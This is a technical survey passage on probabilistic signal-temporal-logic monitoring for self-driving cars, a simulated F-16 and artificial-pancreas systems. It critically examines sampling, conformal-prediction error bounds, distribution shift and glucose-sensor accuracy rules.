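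Quansah and Bonnah report that SENTIL took 8.3 seconds to analyse a collision scenario with a failure probability of one in ten million, using multilevel splitting on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor (GPU). Plain sampling on the server's main processor took 4,200 seconds, about 506 times as long. This comparison changes both the method and the hardware, and the hardware might explain much of the difference. In their other benchmarks, with 100,000 trajectories each, the GPU ranged from slower than the main processor to 557 times as fast.

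The paper also reports that splitting can resolve probabilities as low as 2.01 in a million, using 54 levels. That is about 20 times the probability in the collision scenario. On average, 78% of the trajectories must have reached each new level, and at that rate one in ten million would take 67 levels. The two results may come from different models or settings, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

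### What fits into a control cycle

On the Raspberry Pi, SENTIL took an average of 9.57 milliseconds to evaluate 60 formulas, or 0.16 milliseconds per formula. Dividing this by the required number of samples gives the time available for each trajectory.

| Task | Samples | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a probability to within 0.01 (Hoeffding) | 18,445 | 8.6 nanoseconds |
| Confirm 0.99 from clean samples | 299 | 533 nanoseconds |
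| Confirm the collision limit from clean samples | 30 million | 0.005 nanoseconds |

The Raspberry Pi's processor runs at 1.5 gigahertz, so 8.6 nanoseconds is about 13 clock cycles on each core. Even a server core could evaluate only about 140 full ten-second trajectories in 9.57 milliseconds. The computer in the car therefore cannot have evaluated 18,445 trajectories for each probabilistic formula in every cycle, and even 299 would have been far too many.

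A threshold of 0.99 becomes practical if the monitor uses a coarser time step and updates the probability less often. At ten values per second, a ten-second trajectory has 100 values instead of 850, and a server core can evaluate 299 such trajectories in about 2.4 milliseconds. Generating the trajectories takes additional time, which depends on the model of the other road users.

The monitor still cannot check the one-in-ten-million limit during the drive. Multilevel splitting took 8.3 seconds, about 700 of the Raspberry Pi's cycles, and by then most of the ten-second period is over. An engineer can do this calculation before deployment and leave an easier part of it to the monitor. If every collision begins with a near miss, and at most one near miss in 10,000 leads to a collision, the monitor only has to confirm that the chance of a near miss is at most one in 1,000. That takes 2,995 samples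 without a near miss, or about 24 milliseconds on a server core with the coarser time step. The one-in-10,000 figure must hold in every situation the car may meet, and it still comes from a simulator.

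## A simulated F-16 and a self-driving car: prediction with calibrated error bounds

A monitor that samples futures needs a realistic model of what can happen next, and enough time during the drive to run it many times. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a single prediction of the rest of the trajectory. The monitor computes the predicted trajectory's robustness and checks whether it exceeds an allowance for error. The engineer sets this allowance by comparing the same predictor's output with what happened in past runs. The statistical method, conformal prediction, works with any predictor, including a neural network, and does not require the errors to follow a known distribution such as a Gaussian.

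### Calculating the allowance

The engineer divides the recorded runs into a training set, which is used only to build the predictor, and a calibration set, which the predictor never sees during training. For each calibration run, the program stops at the moment when the monitor would make its prediction, predicts the rest and calculates

error = predicted robustness − actual robustness

A positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic. The program sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

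p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where K is the number of calibration runs, δ is the permitted error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. This error is the allowance, C. During operation, the monitor reports "safe" only if the predicted robustness is greater than C.

Here are nine invented calibration runs of a car that has to keep a minimum gap.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
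| Predicted robustness (m) | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Actual robustness (m) | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 4.0 | −0.1 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Error (m) | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

For an error rate of 20%, p is 10 × 0.8, or 8, and the eighth smallest error is 1.2 metres. The monitor reports "safe" for a predicted robustness of 1.5 metres but not for 1 metre. In the second case the car may still keep its distance, but the prediction isn't accurate enough to show it.

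With 999 calibration runs and an error rate of 1%, C is the 990th smallest error. If a new run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs, its error is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks when it is added to the other 999. It exceeds C only if it is among the ten largest, which has a probability of 1%. Otherwise, the actual robustness is at least the predicted robustness minus C, so a "safe" verdict is correct.

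An error rate of 1% requires at least 99 calibration runs, and with exactly 99, C is the largest error. The one-in-ten-million collision limit requires at least 9,999,999 runs.

### One bound or many

Lindemann and colleagues call this the direct method because it bounds the robustness itself. Their indirect method bounds the error of each predicted state separately. If the gap predicted for four seconds ahead is 8 metres and the error bound for that moment is 1.5 metres, the monitor uses the worst case of 6.5 metres. It then calculates the robustness of the formula from these worst cases and reports "safe" if the result is positive. The reasoning is the same as in STL erosion, except that the radius comes from recorded errors instead of a noise model.

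All the bounds have to hold at once, so the indirect method divides the permitted error rate among the predicted steps. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, each step gets 0.01%, and the minimum number of calibration runs rises from 99 to 9,999. The bounds also become wider, so the monitor reports "safe" less often.

In return, the engineer learns which part of the formula is at risk and when. If the worst-case gap is too small only in the sixth second, the car's planner can change that part of the path. The direct method gives only one number for the whole formula. When the requirement changes, neither method needs a new predictor, but the direct method needs a new C. The bounds on the states remain valid for any formula with the same or a shorter time horizon.

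### The aircraft and the car

The first test simulated an F-16 fighter jet manoeuvring to avoid the ground. The altitude had to stay at or above 750 metres for the next 200 time steps, or two seconds. Each run began with a random speed, altitude and orientation. The predictor was an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier values. It received only the altitudes observed so far. Lindemann and colleagues used 1,520 runs for training, 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing, with an error rate of 5%.

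With these numbers, the direct method takes the 5,397th smallest of the 5,680 errors. The indirect method allows each step an error rate of only 0.025%, so at every step it has to take the largest of the 5,680 errors. One unusually bad prediction can therefore determine the bound.

The second test used a car in the CARLA simulator on a long 180-degree left turn. Two neural networks drove the car in separate runs. One had learned to imitate an expert driver, and the other used a safety function learned from expert demonstrations. The first requirement was that the car's distance from the centre of the lane never exceed 2.25 after the first ten seconds. The second was that whenever this distance reached 1.25, a five-second period at or below 1.25 had to begin within five seconds. Each controller had 700 training runs, 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs. With so few calibration runs, the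 indirect method could have covered only ten predicted steps, so the researchers used only the direct method.

The target in the middle column is 95. The last column shows the number of runs in which the monitor did not wrongly report "safe". The results for the second driving requirement are in the full account by Lindemann and colleagues.

| Test, direct method | Error no larger than C (of 100 runs) | No false "safe" verdict (of 100 runs) |
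|---|---|---|
| F-16, altitude | 96 | 100 |
| Imitating controller, lane limit | 95 | 99 |
| Imitating controller, recovery | 98 | 99 |
| Safety-function controller, lane limit | 95 | 100 |
| Safety-function controller, recovery | 92 | 98 |

The result of 92 is consistent with the theory, because with 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs, a result of 92 or lower happens by chance about one time in six.

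The last column counts every run without a "safe" verdict as a success, so a monitor that never reported "safe" would score 100 in every row. Lindemann and colleagues do not give the number of "safe" verdicts, so we cannot calculate how many of them were wrong. The indirect method also scored 100 for the F-16, although its robustness estimates were more cautious.

### Quantitative predictive monitoring

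An LSTM predicts one trajectory, but a stochastic system can continue in many ways from the same state. *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi, 2022) presents quantitative predictive monitoring (QPM), which trains a neural network to predict the range of robustness directly from the current state, without predicting a trajectory.

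Before deployment, a simulator generates 50 trajectories from each of several thousand states. The network learns to estimate the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of robustness for a given state. The program then calibrates the range between the estimated 5th and 95th percentiles. For each calibration trajectory, it measures how far the actual robustness lies outside the range, recording a negative distance if it lies inside. It uses a high quantile of these distances, τ, as the correction. The monitor moves both ends of the range outwards by τ, or inwards if τ is negative.

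Suppose the network predicts a range from 0.4 to 3.1 metres and τ is 0.2. The corrected range is 0.2 to 3.3 metres, which is entirely positive, so the monitor classifies the state as "safe". If τ were 0.5, the range would start at −0.1 metres and the state would be "risky". An entirely negative range means "unsafe".

The lower end is an estimate of value at risk at the 5% level, so if it were exact, a positive value would meet a PrSTL threshold of 0.95. The calculation takes microseconds on a graphics processor because the simulations are run in advance. Generating the data took around 20 hours for the largest models, and training took up to six hours. Each new formula also requires a new network.

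Cairoli and colleagues tested QPM on models of automated anaesthesia, a heated tank, multi-room heating, and networks of genes that suppress each other. They compared each verdict with 500 simulated trajectories from the same state. "Uncertain" in the table means that the monitor called a safe or unsafe state risky.

| Requirement | Correct | Uncertain | Wrong | Robustness within the range (target 90%) |
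|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia, "always" | 83.0% | 14.5% | 2.5% | 88.0% |
| Anaesthesia, "eventually" | 95.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 91.3% |
| Two heated rooms, room 1 | 99.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 90.2% |
| Two heated rooms, room 2 | 86.5% | 11.0% | 2.5% | 91.6% |
| Two genes, gene 1 | 89.5% | 7.0% | 3.5% | 89.9% |
| Two genes, gene 2 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 2.5% | 89.6% |

According to the text, the 90% target was always met, but three of these six rows are slightly below it. In the first row, every wrong verdict was "safe" for an unsafe state. These errors make up 2.5% of all states, so they must make up a larger share of the "safe" verdicts. The corrected ranges were on average 34% wider than the true ones, and 170% wider in the first anaesthesia test.

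The researchers also combine the monitors of two requirements, φ and ψ, into one for "φ and ψ". Their simplest method merges the two ranges. The merged range does not always have the same guarantee as each original, although they state that it does. Suppose both ranges are identical and each has 5% of its robustness values below it and 5% above. If both values are too high in the same 5% of runs but too low in different runs, the smaller of the two values is outside the merged range in 15% of runs, not 10%. In the experiments, the merged ranges still had 90.6% to 94% coverage. Their second method recalibrates the combined range, which avoids this problem.

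### Logic-calibrated uncertainty

A network can also estimate the uncertainty of its own predictions. *Predictive Monitoring with Logic-Calibrated Uncertainty for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ma, Stankovic and colleagues, 2021), from the embedded-software conference EMSOFT, uses networks whose predictions vary slightly from run to run, for instance because a random part of the network is switched off each time. The spread of these predictions gives a Gaussian distribution for each future moment. Intervals around the means of these distributions form a band called a flowpipe.

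The logic STL-U distinguishes strong from weak satisfaction. A flowpipe strongly satisfies "the air quality index stays below 50 for two hours" if its whole band stays below 50, and weakly satisfies it if at least one path through the band does. The monitor can also calculate the confidence levels at which a flowpipe strongly satisfies the requirement.

The width of the band depends on settings such as the share of the network to switch off. Standard methods choose these settings by the accuracy of the individual predictions. Ma, Stankovic and colleagues choose them by how well the monitor's verdicts on the predictions agree with its verdicts on the real data, so they call the uncertainty logic-calibrated. This criterion beat six others on real air-quality and traffic data. In a simulated city with 390 requirements, the monitor checked 130,000 flowpipes in about 281 seconds, or 2.2 milliseconds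 each.

The confidence levels are hard to trust, though. The published interval is the mean plus or minus a multiple of σ/√N, where N is the number of samples the Gaussian is based on. This is the usual interval for the *mean*, and a new value can easily fall outside it. Suppose the predicted index is 45, σ is 10 and N is 100. The 95% interval is 43 to 47, so the flowpipe strongly satisfies the requirement at that moment. But a new value would have only a 69% chance of being below 50, and an interval containing 95% of new values would run from 25 to 65.

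Tuning the settings may compensate for some of this, but it does not guarantee the 95%. Cairoli and colleagues object more generally in their 2022 paper that the uncertainty estimated by such networks does not reliably match the errors observed in practice. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by measuring the errors.

### What the 1% refers to

Lindemann and colleagues state in their theorem that the requirement holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the predicted robustness exceeds C. They note that their probabilities are unconditional, so what they prove is that, averaged over all drives, the chance of getting a "safe" verdict *and* violating the requirement is at most δ. The same bound doesn't necessarily hold among only the drives that get a "safe" verdict, though an engineer could easily read the theorem that way.

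With an error rate of 1%, about 100 of 10,000 drives may therefore have a false "safe" verdict. How serious this is depends on how often the monitor reports "safe".

| Drives with a "safe" verdict | False "safe" verdicts allowed | Possible error rate among "safe" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 | 100 | 1.05% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 500 | 100 | 20% |

These are upper limits, and the actual error rate may be much lower. But there is reason to expect more errors among "safe" verdicts than among other predictions, because the monitor selects drives with high predicted robustness, and some predictions are high because they are too optimistic. Yan and colleagues' guarantee for drones has a similar weakness if an operator looks only at readings that passed the consistency test.

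The average also hides differences between situations. Suppose 95% of drives take place in dry weather, where the error exceeds C in 0.5% of cases, and 5% in rain, where it does so in 10%. The overall rate is 0.975%, so the guarantee holds, but the rate in rain is ten times the stated 1%. This matters because a PrSTL requirement concerns the probability from the car's *current* state. Cairoli and colleagues set out to cover 90% of the robustness values from every state, but the calibration theorem they use guarantees 90% coverage only on average over states.

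The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 runs, one set in 20 gives a C that new errors exceed more than about 1.57% of the time. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that new errors will exceed this particular C at most 1% of the time can use the 995th smallest error instead of the 990th. Lindemann and colleagues note that every new run strictly requires a new calibration set, but that reusing one makes little difference when it is large.

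The theorem applies to one prediction time chosen in advance, such as 2.3 seconds into the F-16's flight. If a monitor makes a new prediction at every reading, the chance of a false "safe" verdict grows over the drive, as it does with SENTIL's repeated intervals.

### When new drives are different

The argument about ranks requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that every ordering of the runs is equally likely. If the share of rainy drives in the example rises from 5% to 50%, the overall error rate rises from about 1% to 5.25%, even though the car and the predictor are unchanged.

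Consecutive states of one drive are not exchangeable either. When Cairoli and colleagues applied QPM to states along a single trajectory rather than to independently chosen states, the ranges tracked changes in robustness well but were sometimes slightly too narrow or too wide.

Zhao and colleagues protect against a limited change in the distribution by choosing a larger C. Suppose the permitted error rate is 1% and the total variation between the old and new distributions is at most 0.005. The monitor then needs a C that only 0.5% of errors exceed under the old distribution. They offer direct and indirect versions of this method, and acknowledge that the size of the change is often not known exactly, so the engineer has to choose a limit. The change in weather could have a total variation of up to 0.45, which is far too large for any useful bound at a 1% error rate.

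*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, a 2026 case study, uses enlarged bounds of this kind to decide when a safety system should override a learned controller. The override begins when the worst-case robustness becomes negative. A negative value shows only that the monitor can no longer rule out a violation, though the paper describes it as a sign that one is imminent.

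If the engineer knows what has changed, weighting the calibration runs can correct for a much larger shift. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) weights each run by the ratio of its type's new frequency to its old one. In the weather example, a rainy run would count 0.50/0.05, or ten times, and a dry run 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53 times. This assumes that rain has become more frequent but affects the prediction errors as before. The weights also have to be estimated from a small amount of new data. Wang and colleagues use the method to learn STL formulas from data, not to monitor a running system.

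Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, make no assumption about the new distribution. Their monitor uses adaptive conformal prediction, which changes the error rate after each prediction according to the rule

δ_new = δ_old + γ(δ − e)

where δ is the target rate, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and e is 1 if the actual robustness was outside the predicted range and 0 otherwise. With δ and γ both at 0.01, one miss lowers the working rate from 0.01 to 0.0001, which makes the monitor much more cautious. Each later success raises it by 0.0001, so 99 successes cancel one miss. With 999 calibration runs, a rate below 0.001 makes C infinite, so the monitor would report nothing as safe for the first few predictions after the miss.

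The long-run share of misses approaches the target however the data change. With these settings, though, the theorem guarantees only that the share is within 100/T of the target after T predictions, so up to 2% of the first 10,000 predictions could be misses. The misses may also come close together, for example at the start of a snowstorm, followed by a long cautious period that balances the average. And the monitor can score a ten-second prediction only after the ten seconds have passed, by which time a collision it failed to predict would already have happened.

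Cautious monitoring leads to false alarms, so Lin and colleagues add incremental learning. The monitor keeps several predictors for different conditions and selects among them during operation. They tested the combination on a small-scale racing car near fixed obstacles and a racing car among moving ones. They report that it detected most violations in good time and lost less precision than adaptive conformal prediction alone. They assume that the monitor has exact information about the map, the obstacles and the car's state.

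They also argue that unfamiliar data alone should not raise an alarm. In a simulation of a pole balanced on a moving cart, they changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of the trajectories differed greatly from the training data, but their robustness stayed high because the controller handled the changes.

### Separate bounds for separate situations

Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) write in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* that no method can guarantee a monitor's error rate in every situation, not just on average. An exact combination of speed, weather and traffic may never have occurred before, so there are no past errors from which to calculate its bound. The paper instead offers a test in which a second program tries to predict from the situation when the error will exceed the bound. If it predicts better than always assuming the target rate,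 the error rate depends on the situation. Given the weather, such a program could detect the problem with rain, but only if the test data include enough rainy drives.

The engineer can get a guarantee for each of a few broad groups by sorting the calibration runs into those groups and calculating a separate C for each. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026) does this for programs that sort signals into classes. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) does it for monitoring. Its groups, called modes, are different ways a drive can continue, such as turning left, turning right or going straight on.

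The GenQPM monitor uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to produce possible trajectories from the current state. A second program sorts them by mode. GenQPM then calculates a robustness range for each mode and calibrates it, with a target coverage of 90%. If the requirement changes, the generator stays the same and only the calibration has to be repeated.

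At a simulated crossroads where the car must not turn right, a single range for all trajectories had an average width of 15.4 and included both safe and unsafe values. Separate ranges for each mode had a combined width of 7.4 and correctly showed that the right turn was the unsafe choice. When the requirement was to keep a distance from another car, every mode was safe, and the separate ranges were 18% wider than the single one. In a test with obstacles in a room, two of the four routes were rare, and some ranges were infinitely wide because there was too little data. For individual modes, between 86.2% and 99.7% of robustness values fell within the range, so some modes were below the target.

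The car can use these ranges to choose its own mode, but it can't control what the pedestrian does. At the junction where SENTIL estimated a collision-free probability of 0.94, GenQPM might give a positive range if the pedestrian waits and a negative one if the pedestrian steps out. To check a threshold of 0.99, the monitor would still need the probability of each action. When a new road user appears, GenQPM recalibrates with generated trajectories of that person or vehicle, so the guarantee depends on how realistic those trajectories are.

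None of these methods limits the error rate among "safe" verdicts. An engineer can measure it by fixing the monitor's rule and testing it on new, independent drives. As with clean samples, confirming a rate of at most 1% takes 299 "safe" verdicts without a violation, and the result applies only to later drives that resemble the tested ones. If a monitor reports "safe" in 5% of drives, collecting that many verdicts takes about 5,980 test drives.

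## An artificial pancreas: glucose limits with probabilities

An artificial pancreas treats type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes. A control algorithm calculates from the readings how much insulin the patient needs, and a pump delivers it. Many patients also enter extra doses for meals by hand (*Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, 2026). The usual safe range is 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL). Lower levels can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death, and higher levels damage tissue, for example in the eyes.

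The algorithm's inputs do not include when the patient will eat, how much carbohydrate the meal will contain or how large the sensor's current error is. Patients also respond differently. In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) injected faults into a simulated controller. Glucose reached dangerous levels in 6.7% of the runs for one virtual patient and in 92.4% for another. On average, this happened about three hours after the fault.

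Insulin acts slowly, and the pump cannot remove it once delivered. Suppose each unit lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL in total, and one unit has yet to take effect. If glucose is now 110 mg/dL and the patient does not eat, it will fall to about 60 mg/dL even if the pump stops at once. The patient's glucose is still within the limits, but the pump alone can no longer keep it there, just as the car that is too close can no longer brake in time.

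### A thousand simulated days

Quansah and Bonnah used SENTIL, their sampling tool, to test an artificial pancreas on the UVA/Padova simulator. This simulator has 30 virtual patients, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts it for testing such systems before clinical trials. With g for glucose, the requirement for one day was

P≥0.999 [ G[0,24h] (70 ≤ g ≤ 180) ] ∧ P<0.001 [ F[0,24h] (g < 60) ]

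The first part requires glucose to stay in range all day with probability at least 0.999. The second requires the probability of a severe low at any time of day to be less than 0.001.

The simulation covered 1,000 days with three meals each, using a different set of seven parameters for every day. Six parameters described the patient, including body weight, insulin sensitivity and how fast the body absorbs carbohydrates. The seventh was the size of the sensor's random error. The 1,000 runs took 4.3 minutes in total.

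In the runs, glucose rose too high after meals in patients who absorb carbohydrates quickly and are so sensitive to insulin that one unit lowers their glucose by more than 180 mg/dL. Their glucose exceeded the upper limit with probability 0.043, which is 43 times the permitted probability. Quansah and Bonnah then reduced the controller's response from 0.05 to 0.038 units of insulin per mg/dL. They report that this restored safety for all parameter values.

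The evidence for the problem is much stronger than the evidence for the repair. Quansah and Bonnah do not state how many runs fell into the problem region, but even one violation in 23 runs would give an estimated violation probability of 0.043, with a 95% interval from 0.008 to 0.21, entirely above the limit of 0.001. If the retuned controller then had no violations in another 1,000 runs, we could conclude only that its violation probability is below about 0.003, which is three times the limit. A controller that failed on one day in 500 would have a 14% chance of passing such a test. Confirming that the controller meets its limits with probability 0.999 takes 2,995 runs without a violation, or about 13 minutes at the same speed.

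The repair is also puzzling. If one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 180 mg/dL, the main danger should be low glucose, and giving less insulin should normally raise the peaks after meals. An overreaction that sends glucose swinging between low and high might explain both results, but the paper does not describe one.

### Whose probability it is

The 1,000 parameter sets came from Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into 1,000 equal parts and samples each part once. This is a good way to find problem regions because it covers the extremes as thoroughly as the middle. But real patients are probably not spread so evenly, so the share of failed runs is not the share of days on which real patients would leave the safe range. The seven parameters also left out the size and timing of meals, although Quansah and Bonnah name uncertain meal times and carbohydrate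 estimates as sources of risk.

An average over patients can also hide who is at risk. Suppose a controller fails every day for one patient in 1,000 and never for the others. Its average daily failure probability is 0.001, the same as that of a controller that fails for each patient about once in three years. An engineer can tell the two apart only by simulating many days for each patient, and this study simulated one day for each parameter set.

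The second part of the requirement adds almost nothing to the first. Glucose below 60 is also below 70, so a day with a severe low also fails the first part. If no more than one day in 1,000 fails the first part, no more than one in 1,000 can have a severe low. The second part makes a difference only if the probability is exactly 0.001 and every failure is a severe low. A stricter limit for severe lows, such as 0.0001, would be useful. Confirming it would take 29,956 clean runs, or a little over two hours of computation.

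Quansah and Bonnah describe this work as design-time validation, and no patient was involved. To monitor a patient against the same requirement, SENTIL would have to start from the current glucose level and the insulin still active in the body. It would also need that patient's parameters and a model of meals not yet announced.

### Clinical targets

Doctors do not expect glucose to stay in range all day. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns targets from the American Diabetes Association's 2024 standards of care into formulas that a program can monitor.

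| | Requirement in the SENTIL study | Clinical target |
|---|---|---|
| Between 70 and 180 mg/dL | all day | at least 70% of the day (16.8 hours) |
| Below 70 mg/dL | never | less than 4% (58 minutes) |
| Above 180 mg/dL | never | less than 25% (6 hours) |
| Probability | 0.999 | none |

A patient whose glucose briefly rises above 180 after breakfast every day can meet all three clinical targets and still fail the SENTIL requirement each time. Changing one setting of a controller is very unlikely to keep every kind of patient in range on 999 days out of 1,000, so the reported success suggests that the simulated days were much easier than real ones.

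"Always" and "eventually" cannot express the total time a condition holds, so Chen and colleagues introduce an operator that requires a condition to hold for at least a given number of readings in a window. At one reading every five minutes, a day has 288 readings, and the 70% target requires 202 of them to be in range. The robustness is the 202nd largest margin of the day. For example, suppose five readings have margins of 30, 12, 5, −8 and −20 mg/dL. If at least three must be in range, the robustness is the third largest margin, 5, and the requirement holds. If at least four must be in range, the robustness is −8 and the requirement fails.

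In one simulated day, glucose was too high during three periods of 170, 130 and 80 minutes. The total of 380 minutes was 20 more than the target allows. The monitor reported the violation at about 20:55, three hours before the end of the day. It needed less than 4 milliseconds per reading to check all three targets.

This monitor treats each reading as exact and returns no probability. But a sampling monitor only needs a verdict on each trajectory, so a tool like SENTIL could use these formulas to estimate the probability that a patient will meet the daily targets.

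### Rules for the insulin pump

The 2021 monitor by Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues can work while a patient is using the device. It reads the sensor values and the controller's commands, and can replace an unsafe command before it reaches the pump. Twelve STL rules define which commands are unsafe in which situations. One of them is

G ( (g > target ∧ g rising ∧ active insulin falling ∧ active insulin < β) → ¬ reduce insulin )

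If glucose is already too high and still rising, and little insulin remains active, the controller must not reduce the dose. The limit β depends on the patient. A program learns β from simulated runs in which faults led to dangerous glucose levels, setting it so that the rule only just covers those runs. For three virtual patients, the monitor missed at most 2% of hazards with individual limits, compared with 21% to 28% with limits learned from other patients.

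*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023; accepted by a journal in June 2025) predicts glucose instead of judging each command by fixed rules. One of its three neural networks predicts glucose for the next 30 minutes, and another for the next two hours. Training penalises predictions of changes that the body could hardly produce, such as a rise of more than 3 mg/dL in five minutes. The system raises an alarm if any predicted value is below 70 or above 180 mg/dL. It then plans a path back to the target range, and the third network calculates the doses.

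Both groups tested their monitors on 20 virtual patients in 17,640 runs of about 12.5 hours, with one fault per run, such as a frozen glucose value or a dose stuck at its maximum. The first two rows of the table cover two simulators, so some results are ranges.

| | 2021 monitor | *KnowSafe*, 30 minutes ahead | *KnowSafe*, two hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous runs missed | 1% or less | 0% | 1.4% to 1.5% |
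| Harmless runs with a false alarm | 10% to 12% | 0.3% to 1.2% | 3.9% to 6.1% |
| Warning time | about 2 hours on average | up to 30 minutes | up to 2 hours |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the 2021 study defined a hazard differently, using a risk index calculated from about an hour of readings. The perfect detection rate also comes with only thirty minutes' warning. That is enough time to stop the pump, but insulin already in the body can keep lowering glucose for hours. *KnowSafe*'s rates count each run as a single case, so they do not show how early the alarms came.

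Detecting a hazard is easier than preventing it. The 2021 monitor prevented 54% of the hazards and caused eight new ones. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the pump, which can only add insulin or withhold it. *KnowSafe* prevented 92.8% of the hazards in 6,545 dangerous runs. Glucose still rose above 180 in 428 runs and fell below 70 in 44, but never below 54. *KnowSafe* intervened unnecessarily in 5.4% of 11,095 harmless runs but caused no new hazards.

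### False alarms, meals and real patients

More than a third of the test runs were hazardous, but the share should be much lower on real nights. If a controller fault endangers a patient on one night in 1,000, a system with a false-alarm rate of 5.4% would intervene unnecessarily on about 54 nights for each real fault. The patient may then learn to ignore the alarms, including real ones.

The simulations also left out meals and exercise, as if the patient had eaten dinner and gone to bed. In Quansah and Bonnah's study, meals pushed glucose over the limit. This omission may be a serious problem for *KnowSafe*, which treats every value above 180 as a hazard, even though a patient can spend almost six hours a day above 180 and still meet the clinical target. In the 2021 tests, a simple monitor with fixed limits of 70 and 180 and rules about the rate of change had a false-positive rate of 99%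 on the UVA/Padova simulator.

Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues tested only the glucose predictions on real patient data. The typical error was 6.35 mg/dL on data from a clinical trial with 45 people and 7.69 mg/dL on data from users of open-source systems. They write that they could not test the alarms because these data rarely include hazards. Controller faults may well be rare in the data, but glucose above 180 mg/dL should be common. They could have counted how often the networks correctly predicted a rise above this level and how often the networks missed one. Only the automatic corrections require a simulator, since trying them on patients would be dangerous.

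Neither monitor calculates a probability, so neither can check a requirement such as P≥0.999. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) comes closer with TSODE, a controller that makes probabilistic glucose forecasts and checks every dose with conformal prediction. As in the F-16 and car tests, this check relies on past data resembling the present, so an illness or a new patient could invalidate its error rate. Ma, Stankovic and colleagues suggest using their logic-calibrated monitor for insulin delivery, where it could lower the dose when dangerously low glucose is likely, but they tested it on city data.

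### The US accuracy rule for glucose sensors

All these systems depend on the glucose sensor. A US regulation, 21 CFR 862.1355, sets accuracy requirements for sensors that send their readings to other devices, such as automated insulin pumps. The FDA first applied it to the Dexcom G6 sensor in March 2018, and its *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) contains the official text.

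The manufacturer has to conduct a clinical study that compares sensor readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. For readings below 70 mg/dL, for example, the study must determine the percentage within 15 mg/dL of the laboratory value, and "the lower one-sided 95 percent confidence bound must exceed 85 percent". The requirements for adults are:

| Sensor reading | Permitted difference from the blood value | Lower 95% confidence bound must exceed |
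|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | 15 mg/dL | 85% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | 40 mg/dL | 98% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 15% | 70% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 40% | 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 15% | 80% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 40% | 99% |
| Whole measuring range | 20% | 87% |

Because the threshold applies to the confidence bound, the result depends on the size of the study. If 90 of 100 low readings are accurate enough, the Wilson lower bound is 84.0% and the sensor fails the first requirement. With 450 of 500, the bound is 87.6% and the sensor passes, provided the readings are independent.

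Other requirements have no confidence bound. When the sensor reads below 70, no corresponding blood value in the study may be above 180, and when it reads above 180, none may be below 70. The rule also allows at most 1% of readings to show glucose rising faster than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is falling faster than 2, and the same limit applies to the opposite error.

### From the accuracy rule to a monitor

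The rule groups cases by the sensor's reading, which is also the value available to a monitor. If the sensor reads 100 mg/dL and is within 40% of the blood value, that value is between 100/1.4 and 100/0.6, or about 71 and 167. Of all readings from 70 to 180, more than 99% must be within 40% of the blood value. An engineer who wants an average probability of at least 0.99 that glucose is above 70 could therefore require a reading of at least 98.

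This margin is valid only on average over the patients, sensors and readings in the study. A particular patient's sensor may be less accurate, and errors may be more common at a reading of 98 than at 150. The rule requires consistent performance for as long as a patient wears the sensor, but a study done before sale cannot show that the sensor on a patient's arm is working today.

The rule also cannot support a probability of 0.999 for a whole day. It permits nearly 1% of readings from 70 to 180 to be wrong by more than 40%. If all 288 readings in a day were in that range, almost three could be that wrong. The accuracy percentages do not show whether such errors occur at unrelated times or within one 15-minute stretch. However, the manufacturer must also describe how often data gaps occur, how long they last, and the rates of false and missed alerts, which an engineer can use when designing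 a monitor.

The sensor errors in the SENTIL study were small compared with what the rule allows, with a standard deviation between 0.5 and 2 mg/dL. A sensor that just meets the first requirement has a standard deviation of about 10 mg/dL if its errors are Gaussian with a mean of zero. Suppose such a sensor monitors a patient whose glucose stays at 90 mg/dL. About 2.3% of the readings will be below 70, and if the errors are independent, at least one such reading will occur on 99.9% of days. A monitor that applied the all-day requirement directly to the readings would falsely report a violation almost every day.

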